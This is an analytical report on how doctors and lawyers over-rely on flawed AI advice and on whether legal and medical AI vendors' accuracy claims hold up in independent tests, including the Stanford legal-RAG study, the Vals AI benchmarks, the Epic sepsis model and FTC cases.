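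That excuse is weaker for logic puzzles, which people can check with a little thought. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, made up of short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people consulted it more than half of the time and, when they did, adopted its wrong answers over 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", and it was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration,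 not a complete map of how people use AI.

### Doctors with flawed advice

Doctors have more knowledge to check an answer against, and some have training in how models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in marked the answers for the range of diagnoses considered,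 the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases given to the flawed group contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points in the reasoning score and 37 in the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. If the flawed advice had no effect on the rest, the share of correct first diagnoses among those who did consult it fell by roughly 50 points.

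The trial lacks two comparisons that a buyer would want. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors with a flawed tool do worse than doctors with no tool. Every doctor had taken the course, so it also can't show how much, if at all, the course helped. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make a doctor's check reliable.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a German-led team (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors responded to mistakes that a model had made by itself. The team built CORA, a retrieval-augmented system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source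 supported it, and could then change their own answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse. But the results differed greatly depending on whether the doctor thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
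| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When a source seemed to back a wrong answer, doctors who had been right gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases. This is hard to call careless, because answers with support were usually right. On the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting source and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random, so the support may not be what changed the doctors' answers. A wrong answer that is nearly right may both persuade a doctor and seem to match its source.

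Apart from court filings, the evidence on lawyers comes from interviews. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a public defender who said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis produce reasonable-sounding text but "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. These errors are the legal equivalent of CORA's supported wrong answers, except that a lawyer can discover them by reading the case.

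### Specialists who were harder to mislead

Doctors also followed bad automated advice before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received drugs they didn't need. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

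Other specialists seem much more resistant. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

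The 7% is less reassuring than it looks, because the 560 assessments include all those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. By the same measure, the dermatology doctors abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But all 17 were among the 48 cases where the doctors had been right and CORA was wrong, or 35% of them. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure, though the 35% measures how well the doctors' check works, while the 2.3% also depends on how often the AI errs.

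A trial of lung pathology software gives stronger evidence that specialists can resist bad advice. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, its error led a pathologist into a mistake under the trial's strict definition. It is unclear why these pathologists did so much better than the radiologists. Access to the image doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had it in front of them.

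*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics in which researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient from the notes of doctors who didn't. They did hardly better than chance, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But the test wouldn't detect a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion a week.

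Experts can also trust algorithms too little. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies of "algorithm aversion" have found it, meaning that people override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The clinical officers in Nairobi, who seldom followed the red alerts in full, may be an example. Doctors can trust one tool too much and another too little, so a hospital can't predict from the published trials how its own staff will behave.

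### How much of this is due to fluency

A model's answer is usually fluent, long, friendly and immediately available, and any of these qualities could make a reader trust it. The experiments varied them separately to some extent.

| Feature | What the researchers changed | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Long explanation or a bare statement | More confidence, no better discrimination | Steyvers and colleagues |
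| Friendliness | More or less conversational replies | False health claims more credible | McVerry |
| Availability | AI answer on offer or not | "I don't know" fell from 17–44% to 1–6% | Marcoccia and colleagues |

The availability of a machine's answer has the largest measured effect, and people defer heavily to that answer even when it contains no prose. The radiologists saw only a category on a standard scale, yet the least experienced got four in five mammograms wrong when the suggested category was wrong.

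None of the three comparisons isolates fluency. A longer explanation contains more arguments as well as more smooth sentences, and a conversational reply may seem better tailored to the question. To isolate fluency, an experimenter would have to write the same true and false claims in both polished and clumsy prose and compare how often people believe each version. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

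The direct evidence on spoken fluency counts against a simple rule that smoother speech always seems more competent. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people played a game with a computer voice, taking turns describing objects on a grid. The study analysed ratings from 56 people, and for 26 of them the voice began its descriptions with hesitations such as "uh" and "um". Both groups thought the voice about equally competent and dependable beforehand. After the game, only the fluent voice's ratings had dropped. Nobody in the game had to decide whether a claim was true, so the result doesn't transfer easily to a legal brief.

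Two smaller studies examined how evaluators judge fluent writing. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) had seven endocrinologists score four AI models' answers to questions about diabetes. The researchers use the term "fluency illusion" for polished wording that suggests more authority than the medical content deserves. Yet the endocrinologists gave the answers lower marks on medication than on general facts, so specialists who set out to grade a text can see past its style. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of evaluation and observed that people relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. People also often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. Most professional reading is closer to the conditions in the second study, because a doctor signing her twentieth note of the day isn't grading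 it with a rubric.

So the experiments don't establish that fluency itself causes much of the deference. Fluency may matter more because readers lose the warning they would get from a clumsy sentence.

### Trials with too many errors

People who favour early adoption have a good point that the errors in many of these experiments were far too common. They affected three of six cases in Pakistan, 12 of 40 mammograms and nearly every film question, whereas the lung pathology software was wrong 2.3% of the time. A trial that adds too many errors to a tool's output will make the tool look harmful even if the real product would help.

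A short calculation separates the reader's behaviour from the tool's error rate. Let q be the share of the tool's answers that are wrong and a the doctor's accuracy alone. Let A be the share of her own errors that she corrects when the tool is right, and L the share of her right answers that she abandons when the tool is wrong. If the tool's errors are unrelated to hers, the tool changes her accuracy by

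(1 − q)(1 − a)A − qaL

The dermatology study gives a = 0.71, A = 0.64 and L = 0.35, and CORA was wrong on about one question in eight. With these values, the formula predicts a gain of 13 points, close to the 11.8 that Chanda and colleagues observed. For these doctors, the tool would have done more harm than good if it had been wrong more than 43% of the time. The flawed advice in Pakistan, which was wrong in half of the cases, would be above that threshold.

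The threshold falls quickly as doctors' own accuracy rises. A doctor who is right 95% of the time without the tool, and who follows advice in the same way, becomes less accurate with it once it is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. The tool can correct only the few errors she makes, but it can mislead her in any of the many cases she would have got right.

So the tool can be worth having even if a check misses a third of its errors. But the calculation counts every error equally, and a doctor who gives up a correct cancer diagnosis does more harm than she prevents by correcting the diagnosis of a mild rash. The calculation also assumes that L stays the same when errors become rare. L might rise, because people tend to check an automated aid less carefully as they come to trust it, and a doctor who hasn't seen an error in months has little reason to expect one. In that case, trials with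 planted errors overestimate the total harm but underestimate the chance that any single error gets through. The pathologists resisted most of the software's rare errors, which is some evidence against a rise in L.

Several other objections carry less weight. The samples of doctors are small (44, 46 and 27 people), but the effects are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. The studies used written cases, whereas a real patient who failed to improve would alert the doctor to some of the errors. Many of the models are also out of date. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o made mistakes that current models would not, so the error rates in these studies are a poor guide to products on sale today. How people respond to a wrong answer probably changes more slowly. The errors that remain in better models may also be harder to notice. All three of the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried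 still failed the hardest film question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

### What reduces the errors that people accept

Researchers have tried several remedies, but on different tasks, so the results are only roughly comparable. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI models, rather than human readers, as checkers.

| Remedy | Outcome measured | Result | Source |
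| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning icon | Trust in a chatbot that gave false health information | No reduction | McVerry |
| Verification button | The same | Lower trust among people who clicked it | McVerry |
| Wording matched to the model's own confidence | Readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong | Better, but their own answers were no more accurate | Steyvers and colleagues |
| Ten cents won or lost per answer | Correct answers despite wrong AI advice | Rose from 7–11% to 14–17% | Marcoccia and colleagues |
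| Incentives on logic puzzles | Wrong AI advice rejected | Rose from 20% to 42% | PsyPost |
| Second model as a checker | Planted errors found in legal briefs | 84.4% | Liu and colleagues |

Warnings are the easiest remedy to add but seem to help the least. The lawyers at Pinsent Masons had a warning in the chat window and still sent the letter. The verification button seems to work better, but people who click an optional button may already be more sceptical than those who don't. Only about half of the participants verified the answer when they could.

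Uncertainty wording is more promising because it tells readers which answers to doubt. People in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This analysis simulated the effect from existing data and didn't test a product that hedges when it should. The approach also requires a model whose confidence is informative, and current models vary greatly in this. The readers' own answers didn't improve because they had no better answer to turn to, whereas a doctor who knows that an answer is doubtful can order a test.

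With ten cents at stake, people asked for the AI's advice less often and overrode it more, but they were still right only about half as often as people who played for money without AI. Courts also use financial incentives when they fine lawyers, though the sums are far larger and the chance of being caught is much smaller. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger stakes, or a threat to someone's reputation, would close the accuracy gap.

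The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. This finding suggests that an AI scribe should make a wrong dose as easy to change as to approve.

Some products explain their answers to help users notice errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased overreliance in some settings but reduced it where checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. A link to a two-line rule is therefore likely to help more than a page of medical reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

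*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Hospitals could build this step into their software, though it would take up some of the time the tool is meant to save. But every doctor in the dermatology study answered first, and they still gave up a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. When a tool drafts a letter from scratch, the doctor may have no separate decision to make first.

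A developer can also train a model to withhold advice that is likely to be unhelpful, which would keep users from following some bad advice. But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that the benefit depends on users staying receptive to the advice they do get, and that few researchers have studied how they react.

Finally, a second model can check the first one's work. Liu and colleagues put errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, based on the kinds of hallucination they had found in real filings, and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4% when it could look things up, a higher rate than most of the human results here. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same flags, only about 41% of the flags were correct. All five models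 did poorly on the subtler kinds of error. False alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid, and a lawyer who finds that most flags are wrong may start to ignore the correct ones too.

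## Whether vendors' claims hold up when outsiders test them

Readers who often miss errors need accurate tools, and by 2023 legal research software companies were promising such tools. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought that year, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate.'" LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) write in *Hallucination-Free?* that none of these companies had offered clear evidence for its claims, and they report the first systematic test of such tools.

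### The Stanford study

The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, assembled 202 legal questions and registered them before the test, so they couldn't later choose only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

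The researchers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no source for its main claims, and accurate if it was correct and properly sourced. Another marker, who had seen only the written rules, re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original verdict 85% of the time.

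| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The vendors were right that retrieval reduces errors, but this comparison may overstate the reduction, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Much of the advantage of the two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's and Practical Law's, also came from questions they didn't fully answer. Their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Thomson Reuters could truthfully have claimed that Ask Practical Law AI had the same 17% hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, even though its full answers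 were more than twice as likely to contain a hallucination.

A quick check would have missed many of the errors. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case with a real citation. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. It also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppresses citations to overruled cases, which would leave readers without a source for the claims most likely to be false.

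These rates describe products from the spring of 2024 and are out of date. Because the test used 202 questions, each rate could also be off by about five or six percentage points. The researchers made the questions deliberately hard and say they were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, not estimating how often lawyers run into it.

### Which product, and which definition

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's main AI research tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides and templates. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported the objection that comparing this tool with Lexis+ AI was unfair. The executive's "nearly zero" had referred to the Westlaw tool and, in context, to made-up case names and statutes. The study had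 illustrated Ask Practical Law AI's failings with a question about a Supreme Court dissent that never happened. A law firm's knowledge officer put the same question to the Westlaw tool and got a correct answer. Thomson Reuters said that Westlaw's tool was "the right tool for this work".

The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which was the right one for the comparison, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the one they had already tested. The critics' complaint about the comparison was fair, but one correct answer was little evidence of how the Westlaw tool would do on the full set of questions.

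LexisNexis's chief product officer told LawSites that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did, and that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate. He said that "linked" meant the user could open the citation and check it, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. Thomson Reuters also said its internal tests showed a lower rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), which quotes a legal AI blog's complaint that the companies pointed to data they hadn't made public.

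The LexisNexis claim mostly held up on its own narrow terms, since the tool did link to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues note that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that standard. They also found that Thomson Reuters used "hallucination" inconsistently. One of its executives appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. A buyer who hears "almost no hallucinations" can't tell whether the seller has counted real cases cited for the wrong point, an error that professionals find harder to catch.

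### Newer tests of the same companies' tools

LLRX warns lawyers to read the Stanford study with caution in 2026, because it predates both companies' current assistants. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a paper from August, still cites the Stanford error rate of about one in six as the result of a recent study.

Westlaw and LexisNexis also sell AI tools that compare the laws of all fifty American states. Westlaw promises "comprehensive reports", and LexisNexis says its tool does in minutes what once took weeks. A newer study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested both tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state may deduct food-stamp debts from someone's unemployment benefits. The researchers took the correct answers from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling.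 They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to develop.

| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" answers it found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool gave far too many yes answers, and LexisNexis's missed about seven in ten of the laws it was meant to find. When the researchers asked the LexisNexis tool about three states at once instead of fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. Lawyers who used the fifty-state search that LexisNexis advertises would have got the less accurate answers.

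Afane and colleagues compare these scores with a baseline of 50% for a system that always answers yes. But their error counts suggest that only a little over 40% of the official answers were yes, so a system that always answered no would have scored nearly 60%, about the same as Westlaw.

The comparison with STARA needs caution because the researchers have a stake in it. They reviewed all 181 cases in which STARA's answer was yes and the survey's was no, and found that STARA was right in 135. They didn't do the same for the commercial tools, which had far more errors to review. But correcting the survey's mistakes would probably change those tools' scores little. On three questions that the researchers checked for all the systems, the survey had missed seven state laws that STARA found. Westlaw's tool found five of them and LexisNexis's found three. If the tools got the same shares of all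 135 cases right, Westlaw's accuracy would rise to about 62% and LexisNexis's would fall to about 63%.

The 135 omissions also show that government lawyers got at least 8% of these questions wrong, even with months of work. A tool that took an hour and had a 10% error rate would be a reasonable purchase, and STARA comes close to that. The commercial tools did not come close to it on this task, even though their vendors had the data and the customers.

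The current assistants have also failed. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. LLRX quotes the court as saying that the cases themselves were real, so a test for invented cases would not have caught these errors.

### Tests that vendors agree to

The testing company Vals AI has produced the most favourable outside results for legal products. It invites vendors to take part and lets them choose their tasks. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* reproduces the summary of its first report, from February 2025, which compared four products with lawyers on seven tasks from large law firms. On each of four tasks, including summarising documents and answering questions about them, at least one product beat the lawyers. The lawyers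 did better at redlining (marking changes to a contract) and at researching company filings. On chronologies, the best product tied with them at 80.2%.

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* of October 2025, covered legal research. Six law firms helped write 200 questions with model answers. Lawyers from another firm, who could use any resource except generative AI, averaged about 23 minutes per question. Other lawyers and law librarians then marked all the answers without knowing who or what had written them. LawSites gives the accuracy scores.

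| Who or what answered | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

The AI products also scored higher overall, at 74% to 78% against the lawyers' 69%. They outscored the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. Where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of nine points. This is good evidence that AI tools can answer ordinary research questions at least as well as lawyers working without them.

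The marking may explain some of the gap. Lawyers scored zero less often than the products, but their answers were shorter and lost marks for leaving out elements of the model answer. Ten per cent of the overall score was for how easy an answer was to read and share, so fluent writing directly earned a few marks. Markers also gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers were false, and readers can't compare it with the Stanford hallucination rates to see how much the tools had improved. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

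The larger problem is that the three largest legal research platforms were missing from the research study. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in, and vLex withdrew before publication, telling LawSites that the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise AI tools. LexisNexis had already withdrawn from the February study after that report was written, according to LawSites' *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025). The company told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the results out of date.

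Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that people would read the LexisNexis withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a damning verdict on its results. LexisNexis may well have withdrawn because of the upgrade, and Lexis+ AI had done best in the Stanford study. But a vendor with a poor score could nearly always give the same explanation, because vendors update their products constantly.

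### How opting in changes a ranking

Suppose that ten products take a test and score 60%, 62%, 64%, up to 78%. Their average is 69%, and lawyers also score 69%. If the vendors whose products scored below the lawyers withdraw, the report covers only the other five products, which average 74% and all beat the lawyers. Each published score is correct, but a reader would wrongly conclude that AI products generally outperform lawyers.

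Withdrawals don't change the order of the remaining products, but they can change what a rank means. A product that came first of four might have come third of seven if no vendor had withdrawn. A vendor that declines to be tested can have a similar effect, because it may already know from its own testing how its product would do.

A vendor's average score also depends on which tasks it chooses to enter. In the February study, Harvey entered six of the seven tasks, Vecflow five and Thomson Reuters four. Harvey scored highest among the products on five of its six tasks, but Thomson Reuters had the highest average, 79.5%. Vecflow was the only vendor to attempt the task on research in company filings, and it scored 55.2%. If Thomson Reuters had entered that task and got the same score, its average would have fallen to 74.6%.

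Thomson Reuters later used the result in its marketing, including *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, which advises law firms to use independent benchmarks to get past "vendor-speak to hard facts". It then says that CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than ten points on each of its four tasks, but no product beat the lawyers on one of those tasks, chronologies. Vals AI's summary probably meant that CoCounsel's lead averaged more than ten points across the four. Buyers should therefore read an outside test themselves, even when the vendor's account of it sounds precise.

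A developer can also arrange an outside test and release little of what it found. The Singapore Academy of Law built LawNet AI, which answers legal research questions. *Grounding Legal Research*, by the testing company Resaro, describes a test of it under a government-backed assurance programme. Resaro checked whether answers were correct and complete, whether the system leaked its internal instructions, and whether typing errors or rephrasing changed its answers. The public summary gives no scores, only lessons for testers, such as that a small change in a legal question can change the correct answer. The test may have helped the Academy improve the product, but without an error rate the summary can't help a law firm decide whether to rely on LawNet AI.

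### Scores for models and scores for products

Vendors often quote a score for the model inside their product. When Harvey announced in July 2026 that it had added GPT-5.6 Sol to its legal assistant, it reported that the model scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench, one of the company's own tests (Harvey, 2026). In the same announcement, Harvey also reported a score of 2.5% on another of its tests, the Legal Agent Benchmark, which gives credit for a task only if the work meets every requirement.

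Both scores can be accurate. If a task has k separate requirements and a model meets each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability

P(all met) = pᵏ

With p = 0.927, the chance of a faultless result falls to about 47% for ten requirements and about 2.5% for 49. This only illustrates the effect, because the two benchmarks use different tasks. Still, a law firm that hears "92.7%" may think it can send out nine in ten documents unchanged. Harvey deserves credit for publishing the low score beside the high one. It has also let an outsider run the harder test. Vals AI (2026) scores models on private tasks, which makes it harder for developers to train for them.

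Those are still scores for models, and a finished product can do better or worse than the model it uses. In the October 2025 study, the three specialist products were no more accurate on average than ChatGPT, but they scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources. So the extra software improved the citations more than the answers, and better citations are useful to a lawyer who has to check those answers.

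Medicine has a similar case. In August 2025 OpenEvidence, which sells a question-answering tool for doctors, announced that its system had scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam. That December, Vishwanath and colleagues compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models on 1,000 items. Some were exam questions and others came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The general-purpose models did better than both clinical tools, and GPT-5 did best. OpenAI made both GPT-5 and HealthBench, so the HealthBench items may have favoured its model. But the comparison undermines the assumption that a specialist medical product must be better than a general one, and it suggests that a perfect exam score is weak evidence of how well a tool answers questions in other forms.

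### An error rate of less than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and said the figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing, but agreed that if it advertised such measures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent auditor.

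No outsider published a measured error rate for the software, and the settlement doesn't establish the true rate. Even without a measured rate, the claim was implausible. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations to support a rate below one in 100,000. If a clinician spent two minutes checking each summary against the patient's record, the review would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

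The wording also left out almost everything a hospital would need to interpret the number. It didn't define a severe hallucination or specify whether the 100,000 were summaries, sentences or facts. The rate could have covered errors in the software's raw output, or only those left after staff had corrected it.

A hallucination rate can look very different depending on whether it is counted per sentence or per note. In the Tortus AI study of medical notes, clinicians checked about 13,000 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would contain 0.44 hallucinated sentences on average, or nearly one for every two notes. Readers can do this calculation because Tortus AI stated its unit, but Pieces' customers could not do the same for that company's claims.

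### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals were buying software based on the vendor's own figures before language models were common. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic medical records, included a model, used by hundreds of hospitals, that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its documentation, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where guessing would give 0.5.

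Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, it flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

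The results probably differed partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently and started counting at different times. If a model raises its score after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, it can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. Epic disputed the findings and said that hospitals needed to tune the model to their own patients. It later rebuilt the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. This supports local validation, because a vendor's honest result from one hospital can fail to hold at another.

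The sepsis model produced only a number, so fluency can't explain why hospitals trusted it. They relied on a vendor's score, and few had the data or staff to check it. A language model that writes convincing explanations would make the same gap between claimed and actual performance harder to notice.

### Accuracy claims and the law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has acted against some untested claims. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, hardly better than a coin toss. According to the agency, Workado had built the tool from a model trained to classify academic writing, then sold it for text of every kind. The final order that August barred the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

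DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so the lack of a test was enough, and the FTC didn't have to measure how bad the product was.

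Both companies were small, and both claims were easy to challenge. Phrases such as "grounded in good law" are harder to disprove, and business customers usually sign contracts that limit what they can recover. The FTC's orders also come late, so they help future customers more than the people who had already relied on the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest that customers or competitors could sue legal AI vendors for false advertising, but they would need an outside test to show that the advertising was wrong.

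### Claims that held up, and products nobody has tested

Vendors' claims have held up best when they concern a defined task and compare the tool with people doing the same work. CoCounsel did better than lawyers at summarising documents, and all four AI products did better than lawyers on ordinary research questions. In Nairobi, the second trial of AI Consult confirmed that clinicians wrote better treatment plans with the tool, but found no clear improvement in patients' health. Retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Stanford study. The claims that held up worst were that errors had vanished or nearly vanished, or that a result from one setting applied everywhere.

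The products with published results aren't a fair sample of those on sale. Vals AI tests products whose makers agree to it, which probably makes the market look better than it is. University researchers choose difficult questions to test bold claims, which makes the products look worse than they would in routine use. Both kinds of test are more likely to cover products that outsiders can access. At the time of the Stanford study, LexisNexis's terms of service banned automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in every question by hand. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that many start-ups made similar claims about their legal tools while allowing even less access.

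Outside tests are also too few to keep up with new models. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the research on legal AI and finds that studies appear slowly and measure different things, from hallucinations in general-purpose models to law professors' preferences between human and AI answers. One study of citation checking found that newer models did not always hallucinate less than older ones, so a buyer can't assume that an upgrade has fixed the errors found in an earlier test.

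Buyers will find no outside test results for most products. This lack of results is weak evidence against a small start-up, which few researchers have had a reason to test. It should count for more against a large vendor that declined an invitation to be tested. A buyer can ask that vendor for its internal results, including the questions, the definition of an error and the number of answers it checked.

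## Whether an outside evaluation can predict performance at work

When nobody has published results for a product, a hospital can still test it on its own patients' records. Testing takes a lot of staff time, which is wasted if a good score doesn't predict good performance on the wards. The evidence so far suggests that a test predicts performance in real use only when it closely resembles the job.

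Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and wants a tool to draft its discharge summaries. These letters tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines to continue and what to check next. The figures for this hospital are invented.

### Testing a discharge-summary tool

The hospital should begin with the decisions that depend on the letter. A family doctor will use it to renew prescriptions and order tests, so serious errors include a wrong dose or an omitted allergy or abnormal result, but not clumsy wording. Staff should write down these definitions and a pass mark before they see any output, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse the tool's mistakes. They should count letters with at least one serious error, since one wrong dose can harm a patient however good the rest of the letter is.

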